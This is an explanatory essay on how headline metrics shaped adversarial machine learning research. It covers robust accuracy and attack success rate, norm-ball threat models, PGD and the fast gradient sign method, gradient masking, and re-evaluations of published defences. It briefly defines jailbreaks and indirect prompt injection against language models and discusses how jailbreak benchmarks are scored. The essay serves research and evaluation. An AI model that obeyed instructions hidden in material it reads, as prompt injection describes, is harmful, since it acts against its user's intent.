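# How headline metrics steered adversarial machine learning research

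## What do robust accuracy and attack success rate measure?

Adversarial machine learning studies how people deliberately make machine-learning models fail, and how to prevent it. For years most of the work dealt with image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, came later. In both areas researchers compare papers by a headline metric, a single number whose improvement they read as progress. For image classifiers it is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each image slightly. For language models it is attack success rate (ASR), the share of an attacker's goals that the attack achieves.

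### Attacks and threat models

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes an extreme case, in which changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel made Inception v3, a well-known image classifier, mislabel photographs. That moves a pixel's brightness by one step out of 255, which nobody can see.

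Whether an altered input counts as a successful attack depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Attackers may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular wrong label (a targeted attack). They may know everything about the model, including its parameters (the white-box setting), or only be able to send it inputs and see its answers (the black-box setting). The threat model must also limit what they may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that researchers should state all this in advance because scientific claims must be falsifiable. Without a threat model, the claim that a defence works is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker who may do anything can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. Sensible limits differ from task to task. Someone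 who writes malware wants a virus scanner to label it harmless, gains nothing from having a harmless program labelled malicious, and can make large changes as long as the malware still does its damage.

Attacks on language models differ because the attacker writes text and usually has no original picture to stay close to. A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against its user's intent. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls this "indirect prompt injection" and attributes the weakness to the way an application joins untrusted text to a prompt that a more trusted party wrote.

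### Measuring a small change

In image research the limit on the attacker is usually a distance. Take a picture of three pixels with brightness values 100, 150 and 200, on a scale from 0 to 255. An attacker turns it into 103, 146, 200, so the change is (3, −4, 0). Three measures of its size are in common use:

- The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed: 2.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: √(3² + 4² + 0²) = 5.
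- The L-infinity norm (L∞) is the largest change to any single pixel: 4.

L2 is one case of a general formula, $\|v\|_p = (\sum_i |v_i|^p)^{1/p}$, and L∞ is what the formula approaches as p grows. The three measures can disagree badly about which changes are small:

| Change to the three pixels | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −4, 0) | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| (8, 8, 8) | 3 | 13.9 | 8 |
| (0, 0, 50) | 1 | 50 | 50 |

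A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance ε (epsilon) of the original. With L∞ and ε = 8, the first two changes stay inside the ball and the third falls outside. If the attacker may instead change only one pixel, only the third change is allowed. Carlini and Wagner did not judge which norm is best, and wrote that none matches human perception perfectly.

Researchers usually put brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, which is why values such as 8/255 are common in papers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard with an L∞ limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection.

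### Two numbers with different denominators

Write $f(x)$ for the label that a model gives to image $x$, and $y_i$ for the true label of the $i$-th of $N$ test images. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the model gets right. Robust accuracy asks for more:

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{\#\{\,i : f(x') = y_i \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x_i\|_p \le \varepsilon\,\}}{N}$$

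If the model misclassifies any point in the ball around an image, that image counts as an error in robust accuracy. The ball includes the unaltered image, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

For an untargeted attack that turns $x_i$ into $x_i'$, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, define the success rate as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\#\{\,i : f(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } f(x_i') \ne y_i\,\}}{\#\{\,i : f(x_i) = y_i\,\}}$$

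Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 400 of those. Its robust accuracy under this attack is 55%, because it still classifies 550 of the 1,000 images correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is 400 out of 950, or about 42%. The two figures do not add up to 100% because the 50 images the model got wrong without the attack lower robust accuracy but are excluded from ASR. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy × (1 − ASR), which here is 0.95 × 0.579 ≈ 0.55.

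The two metrics can therefore rank models differently. Suppose a second model classifies 800 of the 1,000 images correctly, and the attack flips 280 of those. Its robust accuracy is 52%, worse than the first model's 55%, but the attack success rate (ASR) is also lower, at 35% against 42%, which makes the second model look more robust. *RobustBlack* (2024), a comparison of black-box attacks, treats robust accuracy as a mixture of a model's ordinary competence and its resistance to attack, and uses ASR for this reason. It notes that ASR equals one minus robust accuracy only for a model with 100% clean accuracy.

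Papers also use different denominators for attack success rate (ASR), so readers have to check which one a table uses. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides successful attacks by all samples, which would give 40% in the example above. Dong and colleagues do the same for targeted attacks, but not for untargeted ones.

With language models there is no true label to compare against. Someone has to decide whether a response achieved the attacker's goal, and the field calls whoever or whatever decides (a person, a rule, another model) the judge. In the simplest case, with one response per goal, ASR is

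$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{goals that the judge counts as achieved}}{\text{goals attempted}}$$

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because the rate is normally the share of goals achieved, not the share of individual attempts that worked. Judge errors and repeated attempts at the same goal can both change the figure substantially.

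The usual ASR for jailbreaks also includes requests that the model would have answered without any attack, whereas Dong and colleagues, working with images, exclude those the model already got wrong. If a model complies with 10 of 100 harmful requests when a user asks directly, and with 40 under attack, its ASR is 40%, but the attack did not cause all 40 responses. To account for this, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that runs shared tests, reports the rate of unsafe answers to the unmodified requests next to the ASR.

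### Upper bounds and lower bounds

Robust accuracy is defined over every image in the ball, and nobody can check them all. Counting only whole brightness steps, an L∞ ball of radius 8 around the three-pixel picture holds 17³ = 4,913 pictures. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values, so the count for its ball can be a number with about 3,780 digits. Croce and colleagues note that calculating robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general.

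So researchers run attacks, which search the ball for a misclassified image, typically by following the model's gradients, which show which small changes would most increase its error. If an attack finds a misclassified image, the model is not robust on the original image. If it finds none, either none exists or the search was too weak, and the result looks the same in both cases. Robust accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a stronger attack can lower the estimate but not raise it. A badly chosen step size will inflate the estimate, as will gradient masking, a property of some defences that makes gradient-based attacks fail even though successful attacks exist.

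Combining attacks tightens the bound if it is done image by image, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. Suppose two attacks each flip 300 of the 950 images in the example, with 200 in common. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 65%, but counting an image as lost when either attack flips it gives 55%.

A certificate is a proof that no point in the ball changes the label. One simple way to get one is interval bound propagation, which starts with the range of values each pixel may take and computes, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on every unit's output. If the lower bound on the right category's score is above the upper bounds on all the others, the image is safe. But the ranges widen as they pass through the network and come to include outputs that no image in the ball would produce, so the proof can fail for images that are in fact safe. Certified accuracy, the share of test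 images with a proof, is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured both ends on the same networks. One network, the teacher, went through adversarial training, in which the training procedure keeps attacking the model and teaches it the right answers on the attacked images. The other, the student, learned partly from the teacher and partly from a penalty that keeps the intervals narrow. These are their results on CIFAR-10:

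| Network | ε (L∞) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack (upper bound) | Certified accuracy (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| Student | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Teacher | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Student | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

At 2/255, the student's true robust accuracy is between 65.08% and 68.39%, while the teacher's is between about zero and 72.41%. Melis and colleagues extrapolated the teacher's lower bound from the first ten images, none of which the verifier could settle within its time limit. The teacher may well be the more robust network, but nobody has proved it. It ranks higher than the student by attacked accuracy (the upper bound) and lower by certified accuracy (the lower bound). Croce and colleagues chose to rank by upper bounds alone, arguing that these are usually much closer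 to the true robust accuracy.

Different denominators also complicate comparisons between ASR and certified accuracy. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares one minus ASR, a share of the correctly classified inputs, with certified accuracy, a share of all inputs. The paper finds gaps of up to 30 percentage points and warns about the mismatch in denominators. In the thousand-image example, that mismatch alone would produce a gap of three points, 58% against 55%.

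Measured ASR, by contrast, is a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve under the same rules, leaving aside mistakes by the judge. If one attack succeeds against a defence 2% of the time, another may still succeed 90% of the time.

### How a metric can steer research

A headline metric can influence what counts as a contribution, which methods researchers are able to compare, and what they leave unreported.

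According to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024), beating the best published score is a key factor in peer review across machine learning. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes the researchers Koch and Peterson as saying that when only a record score earns a prestigious publication, small improvements to proven methods become the safest thing to work on. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes adversarial machine learning competitions in which attackers scored by lowering robust accuracy and defenders by keeping it high. But work that earns credit isn't necessarily useful. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a jailbreak's attack success rate was only weakly aligned with how much it improved a model's defences when developers used it as a test case.

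Comparing methods by a shared metric requires a procedure that gives trustworthy values for every entrant, and some methods do not fit the procedure. Croce and colleagues excluded three kinds of classifier from their leaderboard because standard attacks tend to overestimate the robustness of such models: those with zero gradients, those that behave randomly, and those that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. Researchers who work on these kinds of classifier therefore have no rank to show reviewers, and Croce and colleagues conceded that the rule could bias the ranking.

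Both metrics leave out information. Robust accuracy describes only one value of ε, the size of the permitted change. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues for reporting the whole curve of accuracy against ε, and Dong and colleagues had already found that two defences can swap rank as ε varies. ASR leaves out even more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) lists how fully the model complied, how severe its output was, what resources the attacker spent, and how sensitive the result was to the attack's settings. On the last point, *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested many settings of two families of jailbreak on three models, and found that the best single setting covered 18 to 33 percentage points less than all the settings together.

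### What could show that a metric steered anyone

This explains how headline metrics could steer research, but showing that they did is harder. The ideal test would compare two research communities with the same money, software and interests but different headline metrics, and no such pair is available.

Surveys of papers are the simplest substitute. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that one paper re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed defences. A metric that rewards new high scores would produce such a ratio, but so would the time re-evaluation takes. They report that in one re-evaluation of defences from a 2018 conference, the researchers spent five times longer rebuilding the defences than testing them.

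Leaderboard entries show which kinds of model people submitted, when they submitted them and how the models scored, but they leave out work that nobody submitted. A rising score also has several possible causes. Extra training data, for example, gives a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy, so Croce and colleagues mark the entries that use it.

Researchers' behaviour before and after a change of metric is better evidence of the metric's influence, especially when the change is sudden and researchers alter exactly what the new metric counts. Even then, several possible causes tend to change at once. Croce and colleagues released their leaderboard together with a code library and ready-made access to more than 80 robust models. If defence research looked different a year later, either the ranking or the free software might be responsible.

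The effects of funding and fashion are just as hard to separate from the effect of metrics. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites findings that research increasingly concentrates on a small set of datasets from a few powerful institutions, and an institution influential enough to set a benchmark may well have money and jobs to offer too. Koch and Peterson observe that several older approaches to machine learning faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014, which they attribute only partly to narrow benchmarks.

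For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists about language-model leaderboards. Those who worked on language processing felt pressure to compare themselves with the best published result, while those in human-computer interaction, systems and privacy reported none. Seven of the eight said they chose models mainly on colleagues' recommendations. Eight people at one stage of one field cannot settle much, and Sadeghi and colleagues make no general causal claim. Still, the answers suggest that leaderboards can put strong pressure on one group of researchers and have little effect on those in neighbouring areas.

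## How did small pixel changes become the standard problem?

Researchers studied attacks on classifiers for about ten years before images became their main subject. They had real attackers in mind, mostly spammers and malware writers, and set limits on the attacks based on what those attackers needed to achieve. The norm ball, which limits how much an attack can change an input, came from other researchers who wanted to know what neural networks had learned.

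### Spam and malware

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the field to 2004, when researchers began to model how spammers get past filters. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated filtering as a game between the filter's owner and the spammer. The owner loses a little when spam gets through and much more when the filter throws away a legitimate message. The spammer earns something from each message that gets through but pays for every change. So the spammer gives up on a message when disguising it costs more than delivering it is worth, and avoids edits that would stop it from selling anything.

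Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 innocent words to each message, the filter missed all 481. A filter that calculated which messages such a spammer would produce missed only 93 and threw away no legitimate mail. This result depends on the generous assumption that each side knows the other's costs and the spammer uses exactly the strategy the filter was designed to counter.

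Distance was already part of this work. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* defined the attacker's cost as $a(x) = \sum_i a_i |x_i - x_i^a|$, where $x^a$ is the message the attacker would most like to send and $a_i$ is the weight on each unit of change in feature $i$. If all the weights are equal, this is another norm, proportional to the sum of the absolute changes. But the weights represent a spammer's effort, which can differ from one word to the next.

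Malware imposes harder limits. Deleting parts of a malicious PDF may break it, so researchers typically let the attacker only add content, according to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of PDF attacks. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov found that their most aggressive evasion strategy got just 0.025% of malicious files past one detector. They guessed that the detector's nonlinear structure made it robust. The same year, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues easily evaded nonlinear detectors by following the detector's gradient to find which additions would help most. The earlier attack had failed because it suited linear detectors, so its failure was weak evidence that the nonlinear one was secure.

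### A question about what networks learn

Christian Szegedy and colleagues arrived at a similar method in 2013 for a different reason. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group was trying to interpret deep networks and looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. They expected the background or the object's shape to change, but the changes were almost invisible. In the text of his keynote lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), co-author Ian Goodfellow recalls that he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the group's paper.

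*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, gives their objective as

$$\min_{x'} \|x - x'\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x') = t,\; x' \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $x$ is the original image with $m$ brightness values, $x'$ is the altered image, $C$ is the classifier and $t$ is a wrong label that the researchers chose. The condition $C(x') = t$ is hard to handle directly, so they replaced it with a penalty and minimised $c\|x - x'\|_2^2 + L(\theta, x', t)$. The loss $L$ is small when the network, with parameters $\theta$, confidently gives $x'$ the label $t$. They tried different values of $c$ in search of the image closest to $x$ that still fooled the network.

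This procedure produces a distance, which is useful for studying how sensitive a network is. It has no ε and doesn't produce a percentage. Biggio and Roli consider it a poor way to assess security, because a real attacker has no reason to change the input as little as possible. They prefer to let the attacker use the whole allowed change to cause the most confident error, and then plot how performance falls as that allowance grows.

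The altered images also fooled other networks, including ones with a different design or training data. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) credits these findings with setting off wide interest among vision researchers. Timing probably helped. Goodfellow points out that until about 2013 image classifiers made so many mistakes on ordinary pictures that nobody found a few more mistakes interesting.

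### The one-step attack

Szegedy and colleagues had tried training networks on adversarial examples, but their search for these examples was too slow for large-scale training. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced an attack that needed much less computation, and measured the size of the pixel changes with the L∞ norm instead of L2.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" bases its argument for L∞, which limits the largest change to any one value, on the precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards any difference in brightness smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier shouldn't respond to changes that small, even if they affect every pixel. But such changes can add up. Suppose a linear model gives each of the 3,072 brightness values in a CIFAR-10 image a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Moving every value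 by 1/255 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the model's score by 3,072 × 0.1/255 ≈ 1.2. Moving each value up or down at random by the same amount typically shifts the score by only about 0.02, because most of the changes cancel out.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. If so, an attacker needs to calculate the gradient only once:

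$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The fast gradient sign method moves each pixel by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss on the correct label $y$. With ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the test images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

The attack was now fast enough to run during training. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to unaltered and attacked digits, the error rate under attack fell to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 91%. But in 2014 adversarial training was still partly a way to improve accuracy on unaltered data, and their abstract reported that improvement instead. In one comparison, the error rate on unaltered digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%.

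### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Networks trained this way resisted the one-step attack but not attacks that took more steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began instead by writing down what a robust network should achieve. For $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta_i \in \mathcal{S}} \; L(\theta,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i)$$

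The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the changes the attacker may make, here those with an L∞ norm of at most ε. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed change $\delta_i$ that gives the highest loss on image $i$. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the average of these worst losses as low as possible. If an image's worst loss is low enough, no allowed change to it fools the network.

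For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, climbs the loss here:

1. Start at a random point in the ball around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring any pixel that has left the ball back to its edge. This is the projection, Π.
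5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In symbols, each round computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

For the same three-pixel picture (100, 150, 200), with ε = 8 and α = 2, suppose the random start is (103, 145, 207) and the signs of the gradient are (+, −, +). The step gives (105, 143, 209). The third pixel is 9 away from its original value of 200, so the projection puts it back to 208. The next round computes a new gradient at (105, 143, 208), which may point in a different direction. PGD is stronger than the one-step method because it recomputes the gradient, while the one-step method follows the gradient at the original image all the way to the edge of the ball.

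Mądry and colleagues used PGD for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 they ran seven attack steps on each batch of images, so each parameter update took roughly eight gradient computations instead of one.

The method depends on how well the inner search finds high-loss images, and PGD can stop at a local maximum, where no small move raises the loss even though another image in the ball has a higher one. Mądry and colleagues tested whether this was a problem by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points with nearly the same loss. The team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist where such attacks rarely find them.

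Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with ε = 8, gave these results:

| Attack on the network (ε = 8) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

With ordinary training, the same design reached 95.2% on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness significant "but still far from satisfactory", released their code and invited others to attack the networks. Researchers trying to improve on the result now had a dataset, a value of ε, an attack and an accuracy to beat.

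### Where 8/255 comes from

The 8 in 8/255 is the ε that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255. They do not explain this choice in the main text of their paper.

Earlier arguments do not explain the choice of 8/255 either. The precision argument covers only changes smaller than 1/255. At the other end, Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half the range can turn any picture uniformly grey, so no classifier can succeed. These limits leave a wide range of possible values. Mądry and colleagues chose ε = 0.3 for MNIST, nearly ten times 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues had used 0.1 on a rescaled version of CIFAR-10, and 0.007 for an ImageNet example.

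The choice of 8/255 is a convention that probably lasted because a new defence could be compared with the 45.8% result only at the same ε, and each paper that made the comparison gave the next one more reason to do so. By the time Croce and colleagues set up their leaderboard in 2020, 8/255 was the natural choice for CIFAR-10.

### Why the norm ball was attractive

Small pixel changes appealed to researchers mainly because they supplied labels for free. Measuring accuracy on an altered image requires the correct label, and paying people to label every attacked image is slow and expensive. If the changes are small enough, an altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so it can keep the original's label. Goodfellow and colleagues described this in 2014 as replacing the human labeller with a rule "that copies labels from nearby points".

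Goodfellow said in a 2018 lecture that ε, the limit on the size of the change, should be as large as possible without altering the true class, so that the test covers more of the possible inputs. He called it a common misconception that the aim was to keep changes imperceptible.

Goodfellow also used label copying to defend L∞ against L2. In MNIST, adding random noise of up to 0.3 to every pixel of a handwritten 4 leaves it a 4, but moves it an L2 distance of 4.8. The dataset also contains a 4 and a 9 that are only 2.83 apart. An L2 ball wide enough to include the noisy 4 can therefore also include a 9, which would be wrongly labeled a 4. In L∞, the noisy image is at most 0.3 from the original, while the closest two images of different digits are 0.76 apart, excluding the 1s, which Goodfellow left out because many look like 7s. He said the choice of norm depended on the application.

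The ball is also easy to compute with. The loss has a gradient almost everywhere, and projecting onto the ball takes one line of code that clips each pixel to its allowed range. Malware is harder to handle because it must still work after it is altered, as Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) point out in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*. No simple formula tests for that, and searching for changes that keep the malware working requires considerable knowledge of software.

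Researchers can work with norm balls without knowing the domain. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum post, speculates that researchers liked the problem for this reason and because one short equation defines it. It adds that the papers are fun to read. This is one reader's guess, but the part about the equation is easy to check against the papers.

Finally, once everyone uses the same dataset, norm and ε, anyone can rank two defences. The older spam work had no equivalent. Dalvi and colleagues scored their filters by average utility and reported separate results for penalties of 10, 100 and 1,000 for losing a legitimate message. Those results may be closer to what an email provider cares about, but they don't give a single ranking.

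### How many papers followed the same rules

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the defence papers that had appeared by July 2018. Many did not state their rules for the attacker, so Gilmer and colleagues inferred them from how the papers tested their defences. They found one set of rules in "well over fifty recent papers": the attacker receives a random image from the data, may change it by up to ε in some Lp norm, and tries to cause an error. The usual measure of a defence, and sometimes the only one, was the error rate under such an attack.

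The count shows that the rules were widespread, but not what share of all research followed them. Gilmer and colleagues set out to examine defences against restricted changes to correctly classified inputs, so they were bound to find papers with such restrictions. They exempted older research on spam, malware and network intrusion from their criticism. Biggio and Roli's count of more than 150 papers on countermeasures in about two years gives a rough sense of scale, but the two surveys used different criteria, so dividing one count by the other would mean little.

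Gilmer and colleagues take the number of papers as a sign that quantifiable rules make follow-up work easier. That fits the timing, but deep learning was growing quickly in the same years and would have brought more papers under almost any rules.

### How curiosity became security

Research on small pixel changes began with "no security motivation attached", according to Gilmer and colleagues. By 2018, many defence papers described these changes as a danger to deployed systems. Gilmer and colleagues quote one that called them a "major security concern" and another that described "a great security danger" to commercial machine learning.

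The shift is visible in papers that start from security threats but treat the problem as one of machine learning. Mądry and colleagues open with self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection, then test on handwritten digits and small photographs. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot illustrate their article with a stop sign that a network reads as a yield sign after a tiny change. But they justify the limit on the attacker on machine learning grounds, arguing that an attack is worth studying only if it leaves the input's true class unchanged. This is the label-copying rule again, and it doesn't account for what someone who wanted to cause a crash would do.

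The vocabulary probably made this shift easier, because a formula with an inner maximisation is easy to read as a contest with an attacker, even if nobody has a particular attacker in mind. The separation between research communities also contributed. Biggio and Roli complain that newer researchers dated the field to 2014 and rediscovered results from the earlier security literature, which also described attackers' goals and costs. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers needed their altered inputs to be indistinguishable from the originals, and could not find a compelling one.

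Goodfellow, who had named adversarial examples and helped invent the fast gradient sign method, co-wrote that critique. In his lecture a month earlier, he showed a photograph of a physically altered stop sign and said that "the norm ball is not the real game". He called the norm ball useful for basic research but irrelevant to most practical purposes, and compared it to drosophila, the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient.

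He had hoped that some simple idea, perhaps a network that tracked its own uncertainty, would do well both inside the ball and on inputs that nobody could label automatically. Instead, the best results came from optimising the performance measure directly, as adversarial training does, and the resulting defences did not generalise outside the ball. After months of public attacks, researchers regarded the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues as highly robust, but attackers could still break it by switching from L∞ to another norm.

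## Why did reported robustness keep collapsing, and what did a standard test change?

The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues withstood months of public attacks inside its own norm ball. Most of the defences that researchers re-examined in those years failed, even when attackers kept to the limits that the defence's authors had set. The people who proposed a defence usually chose the attacks used to test it. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a weak attack overstates robustness.

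Reported robustness can be inflated without anyone cheating. Suppose a team tries twenty ideas, measures each with the same attack and publishes the one with the highest score. An idea may score well because it makes the network more robust or because it disables that particular attack, and picking the highest score favours both. The burden of proof is also uneven. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, while proving the defence robust requires showing that no attack can succeed.

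### How gradient masking inflates a score

The best-documented cause of inflated scores is gradient masking, which can come from something as trivial as the scale of a network's outputs.

Suppose a linear classifier with two categories scores the correct one 5 points higher than the other on a CIFAR-10 photograph. Each of the photograph's 3,072 brightness values affects that lead with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker who moves every value by 8/255 in the harmful direction lowers the lead by 3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255 ≈ 9.6, from 5 to −4.6, so the classifier is not robust on this image.

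Multiplying both scores by 1,000 doesn't change the label the classifier gives any image, but it can remove the gradient that PGD follows. PGD normally climbs the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct category. The gradient of that loss is proportional to 1 − p. With the original scores, 1 − p is 1/(1 + e⁵) ≈ 0.007, which is sufficient because an L∞ attack uses only the gradient's sign. With the enlarged scores, 1 − p is about e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow and stays at its random starting point. That starting point typically changes the original lead of 5 by only about 0.1, so the attack fails and the image counts as robust.

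In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) examined a published CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel until they divided its scores by a constant. They also tested a published network by Pang and colleagues. Its accuracy was 89.48% under a version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but fell to 0.00% under a version whose loss ignores the scale of the scores. Pang and colleagues had reported 31.4%, so their attack was stronger than the first version but weaker than the second.

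Athalye and colleagues use the name "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design. They describe three ways it arises and a remedy for each:

- **Shattered gradients.** The defence contains an operation without a useful gradient, such as rounding pixels to a few brightness levels. The attacker runs the defence as it is, but computes the gradient as if a smooth function stood in place of that operation. If the operation returns nearly the same image, the attacker can simply pretend that it does nothing. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
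- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence changes the image or the network at random, so a single gradient reflects a single random draw. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defence runs the image through a long chain of computations, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit along the way. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of another variable, so that the search covers only images that the chain would leave unchanged.

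Masking also leaves detectable signs. An attacker who sees the whole network should do at least as well as one who sees only its outputs, so something is wrong if a black-box attack beats a white-box one. Results are also suspicious if one gradient step works better than many, or if trying 100,000 random points in the ball finds errors that the gradient attack missed. With no limit on the size of the change, accuracy should fall to zero, because the attacker can replace the whole image.

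### Detectors, 2017

By 2017 several groups had given up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors, from the first seven papers to propose them, against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first attacker knows nothing about the detector, so they fool only the classifier and hope the result gets past the detector too. The second knows the detector's design but not its parameters. The third also knows the parameters and attacks the classifier and detector together.

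Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was in use. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

The results for two of the detectors depended heavily on this choice of attacker. Grosse and colleagues had retrained a classifier with an extra category for adversarial examples, and Gong and colleagues had trained a separate network to spot them. On MNIST, they caught 98.5% and 98%, respectively, of the examples that Carlini and Wagner's attack produced for the undefended classifier. Carlini and Wagner then aimed the same attack at the defended systems. For Gong's, they combined the classifier and detector into one function with an extra category, so that any image it gave an ordinary label also passed the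 detector. The attack succeeded every time on both systems. The average L2 size of the change it needed rose from 2.05 without a detector to 2.26 with Grosse's and 2.31 with Gong's.

Carlini and Wagner tested the detectors on CIFAR-10, although neither team had claimed robustness there. When the detectors caught 70% of adversarial examples, they also rejected 40% of ordinary images.

### Defences at one conference, 2018

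Athalye and colleagues tested defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They included all nine accepted papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, and kept to the threat model each paper stated. Because they did not pick out weak-looking papers, the result gives some indication of what reviewers were accepting at the time.

Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Four of those seven fell to 0% accuracy and two others to 5% and 9%. The seventh kept 55% because flaws in its implementation interfered with the attack that should have worked best, but Athalye and colleagues consider its basic idea broken too. Where a paper had combined its idea with adversarial training, these figures are for the idea alone.

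Both defences without obfuscated gradients were forms of adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing to contradict its published claims. They also noted that its developers had already run all the checks for obfuscated gradients.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests, 2020

After 2018, researchers could no longer easily publish a defence tested only with ready-made attacks. They were expected to use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

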